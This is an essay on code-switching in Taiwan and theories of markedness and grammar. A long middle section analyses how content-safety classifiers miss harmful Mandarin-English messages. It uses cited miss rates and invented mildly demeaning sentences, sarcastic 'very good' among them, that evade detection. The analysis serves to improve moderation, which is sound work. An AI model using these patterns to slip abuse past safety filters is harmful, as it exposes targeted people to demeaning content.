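Myers-Scotton's categories overlap with two older ones from the linguist John Gumperz, situational and metaphorical switching. In situational switching, speakers change language because the participants, topic or setting has changed. In Wei's examples from Taiwan, people switch to English, Japanese or Mandarin to signal professionalism and authority, and to Hokkien, Hakka or Cantonese to signal solidarity. In metaphorical switching, the situation stays the same, and the speaker uses the associations of another language to express a feeling, make a joke or challenge someone.

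In one of Gumperz's examples, which Auer quotes, an Indian father walks through a train compartment behind his five-year-old son, who is wavering from side to side. The father says "Keep straight" in English and then repeats it in Hindi. Gumperz played recordings like this to other bilinguals, who tended to hear a switch into the family's own language as a personal appeal and a switch out of it as a warning. He called the two languages the "we-code" and the "they-code", and he cautioned that the distinction does not predict which language a person will use.

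In Gumperz's terms, the Nairobi guard's switch to Luyia is situational and the bank customer's switch to Luo is metaphorical. Mixed Turkish-German talk fits neither type, because speakers usually switch without responding to anything in the situation or making a particular point.

It is also often hard to tell whether a situation has changed. Joshua Fishman, who studied Puerto Ricans in New York, recorded a boss dictating a business letter in English. After a remark about the addressee's support for the Puerto Rican parade, the boss asked the secretary in Spanish, "Were you at the parade?" The new topic may have called for Spanish, or the switch to Spanish may have turned a business meeting into a chat. An analyst using Myers-Scotton's model faces a similar difficulty, but at least knows what to find out, which is whether the secretary already expected Spanish when the parade came up.

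### Speakers who calculate

The rational-choice version borrows from the social theorist Jon Elster, who explains behaviour through a series of filters that narrow a person's options. In *Calculating Speakers*, the first filter is external limits, such as the languages the speaker knows and the speaker's social position. The second is internal and includes the speaker's sense of which choices are marked and gut feelings left by earlier experiences. At the third, the speaker weighs desires and beliefs and chooses the option with the best expected return.

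"Return" here means more than practical advantage. As Wei summarises the theory, speakers present the persona that will serve them best, in whatever ways matter to them. A marked choice can bring a larger return than an unmarked one, but it is riskier. The bank customer, for example, might have received only a colder refusal.

Myers-Scotton (2000), in *Explaining the role of norms and rationality in codeswitching*, also explains how norms change. Unmarked choices follow existing norms, while marked choices are attempts to create new ones. If enough attempts succeed, the marked choice becomes unmarked. The first Taiwanese to use "man" as a Mandarin adjective were presumably making a marked choice, and people who use it now probably are not.

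### English at home and on the bus

Wei applies the rational-choice version to quarrels between Taiwanese students and their parents. Most college students talk to their parents in a mix of Mandarin and Hokkien, so the mix is unmarked for these families. Switching occasionally into English or Japanese is a less preferred choice, and insisting on speaking only English or Japanese is a fully marked one. Some of Wei's students said they did this now and then during arguments. Wei interprets it as a claim to independence, possibly even a "defection" from the usual power relations between parent and child.

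This example shows all three filters. The student must know enough English to keep speaking it, sense that it will annoy the parents, and want the annoyance or the distance more than a quick end to the quarrel. Parents who know little English may miss the words but still understand the message. However, the evidence comes from what students said in a class discussion. It also concerns replacing the family's languages altogether, which is a much stronger signal than using one English word in a Mandarin sentence.

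Wei traces the associations of these languages to Taiwan's history. Under Japanese rule, from 1895 to 1945, the authorities promoted Japanese as the national language, and for the next four decades the Kuomintang government did the same with Mandarin. Both governments banned competing languages at some point. Japanese and then Mandarin gained prestige through their use in schools and offices, while Hokkien and Hakka had much less chance to gain it this way. English now has similar prestige through education and trade.

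In public, a switch to English can make an insult worse. Su and Lee (2022), in *Metadiscourse of impoliteness, language ideology, and identity*, examined YouTube comments on a video in which a Taiwanese American insulted a bus driver in Taiwan in English. Commenters were offended mainly by the abusive language and the use of English. Their reactions depended partly on whether they saw the passenger as a foreigner, an "ABC" (American-born Chinese) or a Taiwanese, and on which languages they assumed the passenger could speak. Unlike a tourist who speaks no Mandarin, someone who knows Mandarin but chooses English to berate a bus driver seems to be claiming a higher status.

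### Where people expect English and where they mock it

The socialite Lee Ching-ching's mixed speech became so well known that Taiwanese people named the style 晶晶體 ("Jing-jing style"). Dropping English into one's speech is colloquially called *lào yīngwén*, and *The discourses of lào yīngwén* (2020) describes resistance to the status of English as a norm. Politicians also mix in English. Many people imitated the "student" and "security guard" line of Han Kuo-yu, the Kaohsiung mayor. According to a 2019 Liberty Times headline, the then premier, Su Tseng-chang, said a speech by Han would make Americans die laughing.

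In an article for the *Applied Linguistics Review*, Liang et al. studied reactions to Mandarin-English mixing on PTT. They analysed 15 threads and 1,145 comments from 2019 to 2022, according to National Central University, where they work. The threads came from six boards, including Gossiping, WomenTalk, two about jobs in technology and software, and one for National Taiwan University.

Liang et al. identify five strategies in the comments. Some users perform mixed language themselves, and some quote other people's, in images as well as text. Others express feelings about it, discuss how people ought to talk, or voice wider beliefs about language and society. Liang et al. conclude that English can divide people economically when employers and others treat it as a marketable skill, and that this provokes resistance. Several of their themes, such as workplace hierarchy and gender bias, concern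 the speaker's position more than the English words.

These threads can't show how often PTT users object to English, because the researchers chose discussions in which people had already noticed it. People don't comment on switches they expect, so any collection of reactions will over-represent marked choices.

An experiment avoids that problem because everyone reacts to the same material. Lin (2025), in *Is Taiwan ready for Bilingualism?*, had 61 undergraduates in Taiwan, all educated in local schools, rate 16 recordings of Mandarin-English speech. In some recordings the English had an American accent, to represent a "returnee" who had lived abroad, and in others it had a Taiwanese accent. Some recordings had English words inside a Chinese clause, while in others the speaker changed language between clauses.

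Listeners rated the American accent as more natural, proficient, native-like and upper-class. They found the Taiwanese accent more approachable but less useful for getting ahead. They rated English words inside a clause lower than switches between clauses on effectiveness, proficiency, authenticity and prestige, and thought such words fitted the image of a returnee less well.

The listeners' judgments also depended on their own backgrounds. Those whom Lin classes as bilingual found mixing natural and effective, while those classed as bicultural thought it communicated less well but was typical of people who had lived abroad. Both groups preferred the returnee.

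The preference for an American accent resembles what Auer describes among elites elsewhere, such as the nineteenth-century Russian upper classes who switched between Russian and French. Their way of speaking was prestigious because the speakers themselves had prestige and few other people had access to good French. Listeners in Taiwan may likewise think well of a returnee for mixing Mandarin and English, but find the same mixing pretentious in a classmate.

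The low ratings for single English words are harder to fit into the markedness model, because inserting single words is the most common form of mixing in Taiwan and therefore often the unmarked one by Myers-Scotton's frequency test. People probably disapprove of mixing even when they do it themselves. In a survey by Wei, some students claimed to use only the standard language and others said mixing could be a sign of poor learning, but many of the same students admitted mixing languages most of the time. Lin's listeners were also rating strangers, not chatting with friends. The choice of words probably matters too, as "low" or "man" might have been rated higher than an English word with an equally convenient Mandarin equivalent.

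Taiwanese people therefore probably expect English most in established words such as "low", in names and abbreviations, and in the vocabulary of jobs and university courses. Mockery seems most likely when a speaker uses English for something easy to say in Mandarin and the audience suspects them of showing off. Han's line meets both conditions, since "student" and "security guard" have everyday Mandarin equivalents.

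### Objections to the model

Auer and the linguist Li Wei (not Jennifer Wei) argue that the meaning of a switch arises turn by turn, from what participants have just said and how they respond. Li Wei objects that the rational-choice version of the model assumes too much about speakers' reasoning and factors outside the conversation.

An example Auer takes from Fiji shows why the immediate context matters. When a relative arrives at an ethnic Fijian household, the host says good morning in very respectful Fijian, with ceremonial clapping, then adds two blunt commands in Fiji Hindi, "come, sit". Everyone laughs, partly because the second line clashes with the first. Both men are Fijian, and Hindi is the language of the country's Indian population. Fijians use it to tease people with whom they have a joking relationship, such as cousins. The joke has an insulting side, because many Fijians would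 think it very negative to class someone as a Hindi-speaking "immigrant". An analyst could learn from a table of marked and unmarked languages that Hindi was unexpected, but not whether the guest should laugh or take offence.

Myers-Scotton replies that a transcript shows where people switch and what happens next, but not why they chose that language. One of Auer's own examples supports her. In a shop in Moldova's capital, a salesperson serving one customer in Romanian switches to Russian when a second customer asks in Russian for light bulbs. Within the conversation, the two languages keep the two sales apart. But Auer says that fully understanding the switch also requires knowing a local rule at the time of the recording in 2008: people in public changed to Russian as soon as anyone wanted to, but did not do the same for Romanian. So conversational context cannot replace knowledge of community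 norms, though it is still needed to decide what a marked choice means on a particular occasion.

Michael Meeuwis and Jan Blommaert, who studied Zairians in Belgium, object that the model takes those norms as given, without explaining who established them or whom they benefit. They also argue that it treats monolingual speech as the normal case and ignores variation within each language.

The criticism about monolingual speech is only partly fair, since Myers-Scotton allows for communities in which mixing itself is unmarked. Researchers can also identify norms from evidence instead of assuming them. Myers-Scotton's frequency test is one way to do this. *Community norms in code-switching* (2025) describes another, which compares bilingual communities using quantitative versions of two models of code-switching, one of them by Myers-Scotton. That approach captures shared patterns in how people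 combine languages, but not the social messages they send by doing so. Wei's history of language policy supplies much of the account of power that Meeuwis and Blommaert find missing.

In Taiwan, their objection is strongest where people disagree about the norm. *(De)Legitimizing Language Policing*, a 2026 study, examines Taiwanese internet users who reprimand others for using mainland Chinese expressions in non-political conversations, and other users who support or resist the reprimands. A mainland word such as 視頻 ("video") may therefore be a marked choice for one reader and an ordinary word for another, and the person who reprimands is trying to settle which it is. Auer similarly doubts whether bilingual speakers in places like Moldova form a single community.

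Other critics doubt that speakers calculate when they switch. The anthropologist Kathryn Woolard points out that people are not always aware that they are switching. In Taiwan, the actress Hsieh Ying-Hsuan was accepting a Golden Bell television award in Mandarin when she realised that she had thanked the wrong production team, and she swore in English. She seems unlikely to have first considered what persona the word would project, but her audience still found social meaning in it. Hsi-Yao Su's study of the reactions, quoted in Language Hat's *Global Swearword, Local Ideologies*, found that most were supportive. People variously associated the word with vulgarity, sincerity, sophistication, professionalism, gender and class.

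Myers-Scotton replies that speakers need not calculate consciously and can weigh up options as quickly and automatically as they choose a polite tone of voice. This answers Woolard's objection but makes the theory harder to test, because an analyst can always suggest some benefit that a switch might have brought. In *A socio-pragmatic analysis of code-switching in the logoli speech community of kangemi*, Barnes and Gimode (2015) studied speakers of Lulogoli, Swahili and English in a Nairobi suburb and found that switching varied with age, schooling, status and setting. They take this as evidence that speakers switch to get the most out of an interaction. But habit could produce the same pattern if people of different ages and backgrounds had learned to speak differently.

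Myslin and Levy (2014) offer a rival explanation that is easier to measure. In Czech-English conversation, speakers were more likely to switch languages for meanings that listeners would find hard to predict, perhaps because the switch draws attention to them. The sentence with "low" fits this account too. By the time readers reach 就是 ("simply are"), they know that a judgement is coming, and they learn what it is from the English word. A speaker can have both reasons for switching, which is why Myslin and Levy argue for statistical models that consider several factors at once.

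### Writing for strangers

Myers-Scotton's examples involve people who can see and hear each other. *Men's Grievances and Discontent?*, an abstract on a gender dispute in Taiwan, describes PTT as the island's largest anonymous forum. Posters there don't know who will read their messages, and readers usually can't tell a poster's age or job. Readers also can't hear an accent, although accent was one of the strongest influences on Lin's listeners.

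Wei thinks situational switching fits online writing poorly, because online writing is both public and private and shares features of speech and writing. Without a clear setting or fixed participants, there is often no change of situation to explain a switch. Metaphorical switching fits better, in Wei's view, since people online use languages to joke and to upset expectations. Anonymity also gives them more freedom, and Wei suggests that the usual prestige of English and Mandarin may be temporarily suspended. That may be true of jokes between friends on Facebook, where Wei's examples come from, but the resistance that Liang et al. found on PTT suggests that the status of English still matters a good deal among strangers.

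Researchers can adapt the markedness model to a forum by treating a board's regular users as the addressee. Regulars learn what kind of language to expect on Gossiping or on a software-jobs board, and researchers could check those expectations by counting. Myers-Scotton's later study of the Malawian family also helps, because it treats marked choices as a way for speakers to present themselves, and a writer can do that without knowing any reader personally.

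The meaning of a marked choice is harder to recover. Auer discusses an email from a Jamaican student that says, in English, "I don't want to talk to you again", and then signs off in Jamaican Creole. The Creole shows that the complaint is not serious, and it works because the writer and reader share a background and understand their relationship. If the Fijian host had posted those two Hindi commands under a stranger's comment, readers could not have known whether the host and the commenter were cousins. The model is therefore better at showing whether an expression is ordinary on a given board than whether an unusual one is a joke or an insult.

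## What the markedness model implies about missed harm

Myers-Scotton did not write about classifiers, but her markedness model supports an argument about which harmful messages they miss. It has three premises:

1. A classifier learns to recognise harm in the forms that are common in its training data.
2. The mixed language that Taiwanese writers expect of one another differs from the language in that data.
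3. A marked switch can itself carry contempt, distance or false authority.

If the premises are true, classifiers should miss harmful messages most often where the community's expectations differ from the training data. Some of these messages would look ordinary to their readers but be rare in that data. In others, the choice of language would convey part of the harm, so a classifier could miss it even if every word appeared in its training data.

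### Do classifiers learn what is common?

HateCheck is a set of English test sentences in which hateful and harmless examples share the same offensive words. In an early HateCheck result cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), four hate-speech detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but wrongly flagged most sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur in solidarity. This is probably because their training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

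The amount of training data in a language matters less than the kind. Sabadin and colleagues ran several classifiers on sentences that express hate without slurs, swearing or open insults. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 24 percent of them in Mandarin and 9 percent in English, although its training data contains more Chinese than English. The Mandarin sentences may be harder, since native speakers also labelled them less accurately than English speakers labelled theirs. Chatbot safety doesn't consistently follow the amount of training data either. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English.

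There is some direct evidence for Taiwanese text in general. In the test by Chu and colleagues, about 69 percent of the harmful messages that Llama Guard 3 missed used 問卦, a gossip-style question format from Taiwanese internet slang that is rare in common Chinese corpora. To show that the format caused the misses, one would also need to know how often it appears in the harmful messages the classifier caught.

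The premise doesn't determine which kind of error a classifier makes on unfamiliar text. It might give a low score because the text doesn't resemble the harmful examples it was trained on, or a middling score because it can't classify the text either way. Low scores seem to be the problem with Hindi written in Latin letters. Three guardrail models that Sabadin and colleagues tested missed between 40 and 77 percent of implied hate in such text, and they flagged fewer harmless sentences in it than in any other language.

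A Tamil-English experiment had the opposite result. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) automatically rewrote English posts as Tamil-English mixtures and ran both versions through a detector trained on English. For the mixed versions, the share of hateful posts the detector allowed fell from 4.0 to 1.1 percent, while the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 6.9 to 10.4 percent.

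Whether the system misses a harmful post depends largely on its thresholds. It allowed a post only if the score was below 0.031, flagged it above 0.80, and sent everything in between to a human reviewer. Of the hateful posts that it flagged in English, 11 percent went to review in their mixed Mandarin-English form. With a single threshold of 0.5 and no reviewers, the system would probably have missed some of those. The argument therefore holds only if unfamiliar harmful text tends to score below whatever threshold the operator has set.

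### Do the community's expectations differ from the data?

Bhattacharya (2024), in *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design*, offers a way to measure the difference. The study used forum posts by Chinese-English bilingual students at American universities, most of which insert a single English word or short phrase into a Chinese sentence. It measured how surprising those English words were to a language model. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

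surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A model trained on Wikipedia gave the inserted English words an average surprisal 11.2 bits higher than that of ordinary English text. Each extra bit halves the probability, so this corresponds to a probability about 2,400 times lower. The model worked only in English, so it scored the words in English translations of the sentences. GPT-2, trained on a broad range of web text, showed the same pattern.

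The figure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because most of the inserted words are nouns, while ordinary text is full of easily predicted words like "the" and "of". But the figure leaves out about a quarter of the switches. Bhattacharya removed words such as "lease", "studio" and "PhD" because a model trained on Wikipedia could not score them reliably, even though "lease" is an everyday word among students renting their first flat in the United States.

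These students are not Taiwanese, and guardrail developers train on more than Wikipedia. The data used to train a recent language model, before anyone trains it to judge harm, probably includes many Taiwanese forum posts. The gap is likely to be wider in the safety examples, most of which are translations into standard Mandarin. A classifier may therefore have learned what "low" means in Taiwan without training on any message labelled harmful that uses the word.

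Expectations are less clear when people write to a chatbot. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of code-switching with conversational AI, suggests that if no unmarked language has yet emerged for talking to a chatbot, people's choices should follow the topic and the language the AI uses. If so, few switches in prompts would be marked towards the chatbot. Marked switches aimed at other people could still reach a guardrail, for example when a user asks for a mocking reply to post on a forum.

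### Can the switch itself do harm?

Suppose someone writes 「他們的中文 very good 喔」 ("their Chinese is *very good*, isn't it") in a thread about immigrants' spelling mistakes. The Mandarin 很好 would have been just as easy to type, so readers look for a reason for the English and infer sarcasm. The particle 喔 and the topic of the thread also suggest sarcasm, but the switch to English is the clearest sign in the sentence that the praise is false.

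With false authority, by contrast, the insult is in Mandarin, as in the invented sentence 「根據 research,他們就是比較懶」 ("according to research, they're simply lazier"). The English word makes the insult sound better founded because of the association between English and expertise that Wei describes. A classifier could ignore "research" and still catch the insult.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that switching languages can create distance. In *Language Choice in Expressing Anger among Arab-English Londoners*, Dewaele and Qaddourah describe a man who switched to English when talking about homosexuality at home, where his family preferred Arabic. They interpret the switch as a way to distance the topic from the conservative values he was used to. On this reading, the switch creates distance but doesn't express contempt, so the example supports only part of the premise.

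Speakers can also use marked switches to be kind. *Intentionality and the markedness model in literary codeswitching* examines dialogue in plays. Low-status characters switch languages to challenge people from a dominant group, but equals use marked choices to soften remarks that might otherwise offend. Playwrights choose their characters' words for effect, so real conversations may not follow this pattern as closely.

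### Where expectation and training data part

Combining what the community expects with what the training data contains gives four cases. All the examples below are invented and mildly demeaning.

| | Common in training data | Rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected in the community** | 「他們那種人很沒水準」 ("people like that have no class") | 「他們那種人就是 low」 ("people like that are just low") |
| **Unexpected in the community** | "Do you understand?", in English, to an immigrant who has just written in Mandarin | 「他們的中文 very good 喔」 ("their Chinese is *very good*, isn't it") |

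Nobody has counted these sentences in a classifier's training data, so their places in the table are estimates. 沒水準 is a standard Mandarin put-down, and a classifier trained on Chinese has a good chance of recognising it. "Low" should be harder to recognise, but a classifier could probably learn it from enough labelled Taiwanese examples.

"Do you understand?" is an ordinary English question, but addressed to someone who has just shown that they can write Mandarin, it suggests that their Mandarin isn't worth answering. Nothing in the question alone would lead a classifier to flag it, however much English the classifier was trained on. The sarcastic "very good" is difficult for both reasons, because the language mixture is unfamiliar and the words are literally praise.

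### What the argument predicts

The miss rate is probably highest for marked switching. A classifier that has learned "low" as a Taiwanese insult can recognise it in thousands of sentences, but a writer can make almost any polite English phrase sarcastic by using it where readers expect Mandarin, so no vocabulary list would cover all such phrases.

Code-switching should be less likely to hide explicit harm than implied harm. In 「你根本是笨蛋,OK?」 ("you're simply an idiot, OK?"), the insult 笨蛋 is plain Mandarin, and the English doesn't obscure it. This applies only if the offensive word is written in a familiar form. Chu and colleagues describe a miss involving a Hokkien expression written with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. A classifier could fail to recognise such an expression however explicit it was.

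Implied harm may also be easier to catch when the text names a group. A list of offensive words that Sabadin and colleagues tested caught some implied hate in Mandarin, largely because it included group names such as 黑人 ("Black people"), which also caused many of its false alarms. PolyGuard missed only 6 percent of the implied hate in Mandarin but flagged 61 percent of the harmless sentences. A classifier like that seems to flag certain topics even when the sentence is harmless. The sentence with "low" names no group, so even a classifier that flags most mentions of minorities might miss it.

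Translating a message into one language before classifying it should help with inserted words. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), translating into English first can be competitive because English detectors are comparatively mature. A translation that captures the Taiwanese sense of "low" could read "people like that are trashy", which an English classifier would probably recognise. But the overall gain may be small. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of prompts for image generators, a filter rated 2.13 percent of prompts unsafe in English translation but safe in their mixed form.

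Mockery is much harder to translate. *Revealing the impact of synthetic native samples and multi-tasking strategies* (2024) found that many English jokes and sarcastic remarks lost their humour or sarcasm when translated into Hindi, often because they relied on puns or idioms. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) left humour and sarcasm out of its Hindi-English tests for a similar reason. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), on Singapore's colloquial English, warns that translation may lose implied toxicity.

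These studies deal more with wordplay, irony and local expressions than with mockery conveyed by switching languages. Translation should obscure that mockery even more, because translating into a single language always removes the switch. 「他們的中文 very good 喔」 would probably become "their Chinese is very good", which looks like a compliment.

The argument also predicts false alarms on friendly banter. For example, someone might post a photo of instant noodles for dinner, and a friend might jokingly reply 「你很 low 欸」 ("you're so low"). A classifier trained mostly on insulting uses of "low" would probably flag the reply. Adding only harmful examples of code-switching to the training data could increase these false alarms.

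The word 你 ("you") might add to the problem. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had large language models label English news comments. Among comments that human raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent of the same two groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Friends who tease each other use "you" a lot. Whether Chinese-language guardrails react to 你 the same way is an open question.

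### Rates and volumes

A high miss rate does not necessarily mean many misses. In the example below, which uses invented numbers and recall rates, a service receives 10,000 harmful messages, most of them in a single variety.

| Harmful messages | Number | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single variety | 8,000 | 0.90 | 800 |
| With ordinary mixing | 1,800 | 0.70 | 540 |
| With a marked switch | 200 | 0.40 | 120 |
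| Total | 10,000 | 0.854 | 1,460 |

Mixed messages make up a fifth of the harmful messages here but 45 percent of the misses. Ordinary mixing accounts for 540 of the 660 misses among mixed messages, even though marked switching is missed at twice the rate. Single-variety messages still account for the most misses. At these recall rates, ordinary mixing would account for more only if it made up more than about a quarter of all harmful messages.

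Marked switches would cause more misses than ordinary mixing if they made up more than a third of harmful mixed messages. That is possible, because people who want to insult someone may use marked switches more than other writers do. Counts of switches in everyday posts can't settle this, because those posts include so little harmful text.

In the example, a developer would prevent the most misses by improving recall on ordinary mixing. Raising it to 0.90 would prevent 360 misses and bring overall recall to 89.0 percent. Doing the same for marked switching would prevent 100 misses and bring overall recall to 86.4 percent. Marked messages could still deserve priority if they do more damage to the people they target.

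An ordinary test would give only a rough estimate of a classifier's recall on marked switching. A random sample of 500 harmful messages would contain about ten marked ones, and if the classifier caught four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 69 percent. To estimate recall more precisely, researchers would have to look for marked examples deliberately.

### Is rarity enough?

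A sceptic could accept all these predictions and still see no use for the markedness model, arguing that classifiers miss whatever is rare in their training data. Ordinary mixing is rare there, and marked switches are rarer still because even the community seldom uses them, so rarity alone would give them the highest miss rate. Myers-Scotton herself uses frequency to identify unmarked choices, which strengthens the objection. Markedness might then be just another name for rarity, and developers could skip the sociolinguistics and collect more text from Taiwan.

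But the same words can be harmful in one place and harmless in another. The friend's 「你很 low 欸」 under the photo of noodles is a joke. The same words are demeaning when a stranger posts them in reply to a migrant worker who has asked where to buy cheap clothes. A classifier given only the text must give both messages the same label, so it will get one of them wrong, however many examples of the sentence its training data contains.

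More generally, if a share *p* of the messages with identical text is harmful, the lowest error rate that a text-only classifier can reach on them is:

minimum error = min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Suppose people post the same sentence 100 times and 30 of those posts are harmful. The classifier can label them all safe and miss 30, or flag them all and wrongly block 70. More training data can help it choose the better option but can't bring the errors below 30.

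Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, built an English test on this principle. They collected remarks from a website about microaggressions (small, often unintended slights) and had GPT-3.5 invent a harmful and a harmless setting for each. "That's a good girl", for example, is praise from a parent to a daughter but demeaning from a male boss to a female employee. Every remark appears once with each label, so a model that saw only the remarks was right exactly 50 percent of the time. Models that also saw the setting reached only 66.5 and 71.4 percent.

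The settings fit the idea that expectations matter. Workplaces made up 28 percent of the settings in which a remark was more offensive and 6 percent of those in which it was less offensive. For families, the figures were 3 and 11 percent. However, a language model wrote the settings, and Zhou and colleagues chose remarks that could easily be read in two ways.

Real comments give a better idea of how often context matters. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comments, while the other also saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. Their labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent.

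That effect is small across all the comments, but few of them were toxic. The group that saw the context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the group that didn't had labelled 9 of those harmless. Sixteen comments are too few for a reliable rate, and two groups would disagree about some comments even if they saw the same thing. Still, context may matter for a much larger share of harmful messages than of messages in general.

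A classifier that is given the context may not use it well. The classifiers that Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained did no better when given the preceding comment. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) suggests that this is because most comments in a normal test set mean the same with or without context, so any improvement on the others does not show in the average score.

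This shows that the text's rarity can't explain every miss, but it doesn't yet show that markedness explains the rest. In an example from Sabadin and colleagues that involves no code-switching, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Telling the two apart requires knowing who the sender is and what they want, and knowledge of language norms wouldn't help.

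Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) come closer to the markedness model in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*. They define toxicity as a perceived violation of norms that causes stress in an audience, so the same text can be toxic for one audience and not for another. Expectations about language choice would be one kind of norm among several. They accept that a hostile message in Chinese would be low in toxicity if the recipient couldn't read it, but a guardrail operator whose rules forbid abuse would presumably still want to catch it.

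The sceptic can also answer that a classifier that reads the whole thread might fail because that combination of sentence and setting was rare in its training data. This version of the objection is stronger, but the sceptic has to give up the claim that counting sentences is enough. It is also close to Myers-Scotton's position, since she too counts choices separately for each kind of exchange. They would still disagree over whether counts from the training data or counts from the board where the message appeared predict misses better.

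### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate the two explanations by holding rarity constant. They would collect harmful mixed messages from one Taiwanese board and measure how improbable each switch is under the classifier's underlying language model. They would then count how often the board's regulars use each expression to identify which switches are expected there, and pair each expected switch with an unexpected one that is equally improbable under the model. Each pair should also match in how explicit the harm is, since marked switches may be harder to catch simply because they are more indirect.

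If rarity alone explains the misses, the classifier should miss ordinary mixing and marked switches equally often. A higher miss rate for marked switches would mean that markedness also contributes. In the invented example, the classifier misses 30 percent of ordinary mixing and 60 percent of marked switches. About 40 messages of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference between 30 and 40 percent would take about 350 of each kind.

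Surprisal is an imperfect measure of rarity because it reflects everything the language model has read, not only its safety examples. A developer with access to the training data could measure rarity directly by counting. Labelling the switches seems feasible. In *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025), two annotators sorted Korean-English switches by function and reached substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their "unmarked" category, however, meant that the speaker had given no explicit sign of a purpose. Deciding what a whole board expects is a different task and may be harder.

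A second experiment could use identical sentences from two boards with different habits, such as one where people often tease each other with "low" and one where they rarely do. Because the text is the same, so is its rarity in the training data. Regular users of each board would read the thread and judge whether the message is harmful there. If their judgments vary with the board's habits, even when the writer's relationship to the target is similar, then markedness explains errors that no amount of extra training text could remove. If their judgments match, the sceptic is right for most practical purposes, and developers would do better to collect more Taiwanese examples.

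## Grammar, script and what the classifier reads

Grammar limits where a writer can put words from a second language, whatever the reason for switching. These limits give some idea of which part of a mixed sentence is likely to be in English. Myers-Scotton proposed a theory of these limits, separate from her markedness model.

### One language builds the sentence

In the Matrix Language Frame model, one language in a mixed clause, called the matrix language, supplies the word order and the grammatical words. The other, called the embedded language, supplies content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, which fill places in that frame.

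*Methods for Automatic Matrix Language Determination of Code-Switched Speech* (Iakovenko and Hain, 2024) describes the model's two principles for telling the languages apart. Both concern morphemes, the smallest meaningful units of a language, such as "low" and "-er" in "lower". Under the morpheme order principle, when single words of one language appear among words of another, the morphemes follow the surrounding language's order. Under the system morpheme principle, the grammatical morphemes that tie a phrase to the rest of the clause come from the matrix language.

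The sentence 「他們那種人就是 low」 ("people like that are just low") divides as follows.

| Word | Role in the sentence | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 他們 | Pronoun, "they" | Mandarin |
| 那種 | "That" with a measure word, "that kind of" | Mandarin |
| 人 | Noun, "person" | Mandarin |
| 就是 | Emphatic adverb and verb, "simply are" | Mandarin |
| low | Adjective | English |

Mandarin is the matrix language by both principles. The word order is Mandarin, since 他們那種 comes before 人, while the English "people like that" puts the noun first. All the grammatical words are also Mandarin, and "low" adds no English grammar.

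The English part can be longer than one word. In 「他們的中文 very good 喔」 ("their Chinese is *very good*, isn't it"), "very good" follows English grammar internally, and Myers-Scotton calls such a phrase an embedded language island. The frame is still Mandarin, because English would need an "is" before "very good". "Very" doesn't break the system morpheme principle because it modifies only "good" and doesn't tie the phrase to the rest of the clause.

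The "-ing" in 戀愛ing ("in love") is harder to explain with the model, because it is a grammatical ending from English, the embedded language, attached to a Mandarin verb. The model's defenders could argue that Taiwanese Mandarin has borrowed the ending, along with words such as "low".

### Poplack's alternative

The linguist Shana Poplack explained switching without treating either language as the main one. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of her rules. Under the equivalence constraint, speakers switch only where the surface structures of the two languages match. The free morpheme constraint rules out switching between a word's root and its ending, so 戀愛ing violates it.

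The sentence with "low" satisfies the equivalence constraint, because both languages put the adjective after the verb "to be". 「我昨天看的 paper」 ("the paper I read yesterday") violates it, because Mandarin puts "I read yesterday" before the noun and English puts it after, so the structures don't match at the switch. The frame model allows the phrase, since Mandarin sets the order and "paper" only fills the noun's place. Poplack could reply that "paper" is a borrowing and that the constraint covers only true switches, which brings back the problem of telling the two apart.

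Neither theory covers every case. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) therefore does not choose between them, and tests whether people and language models can recognise natural switching. It takes real mixed sentences and translates one word next to the switch. In a Chinese-English example, the speaker said 知道 ("know") and continued in English with "what they want to do in the future"; the altered version replaces 知道 with "know". A bilingual judge picked the original in 79.6 percent of the Chinese-English pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent.

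In a follow-up, *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) trained a very small neural network on German-English pairs. It received only each word's part of speech, language and grammatical links to other words. The network matched human judges on German-English, at 79.4 percent, but reached only 66.7 percent on Chinese-English. Grammar evidently helps to predict switches, but patterns from German and English carry over only partly to Chinese. The Chinese-English sentences also came from speech, while the network had learned from tweets.

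Large language models did little better on Chinese-English. Meta's Llama 3 scored 66.2 percent with 1 billion parameters and 67.7 percent with 405 billion, although size helped considerably with most other language pairs. Across the pairs, the models' probabilities changed most when a grammatical word was altered, as one would expect if the models had learned something like Myers-Scotton's distinction between frame and content.

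### The frame in Mandarin-English speech

The main evidence on Mandarin-English code-switching comes from SEAME, a collection of recorded conversations. According to *Integrating Knowledge in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition for Mandarin-English Code-Switching* (2021), SEAME's 157 speakers were young adults from Singapore and Malaysia. None were from Taiwan, where English has a smaller role in daily life.

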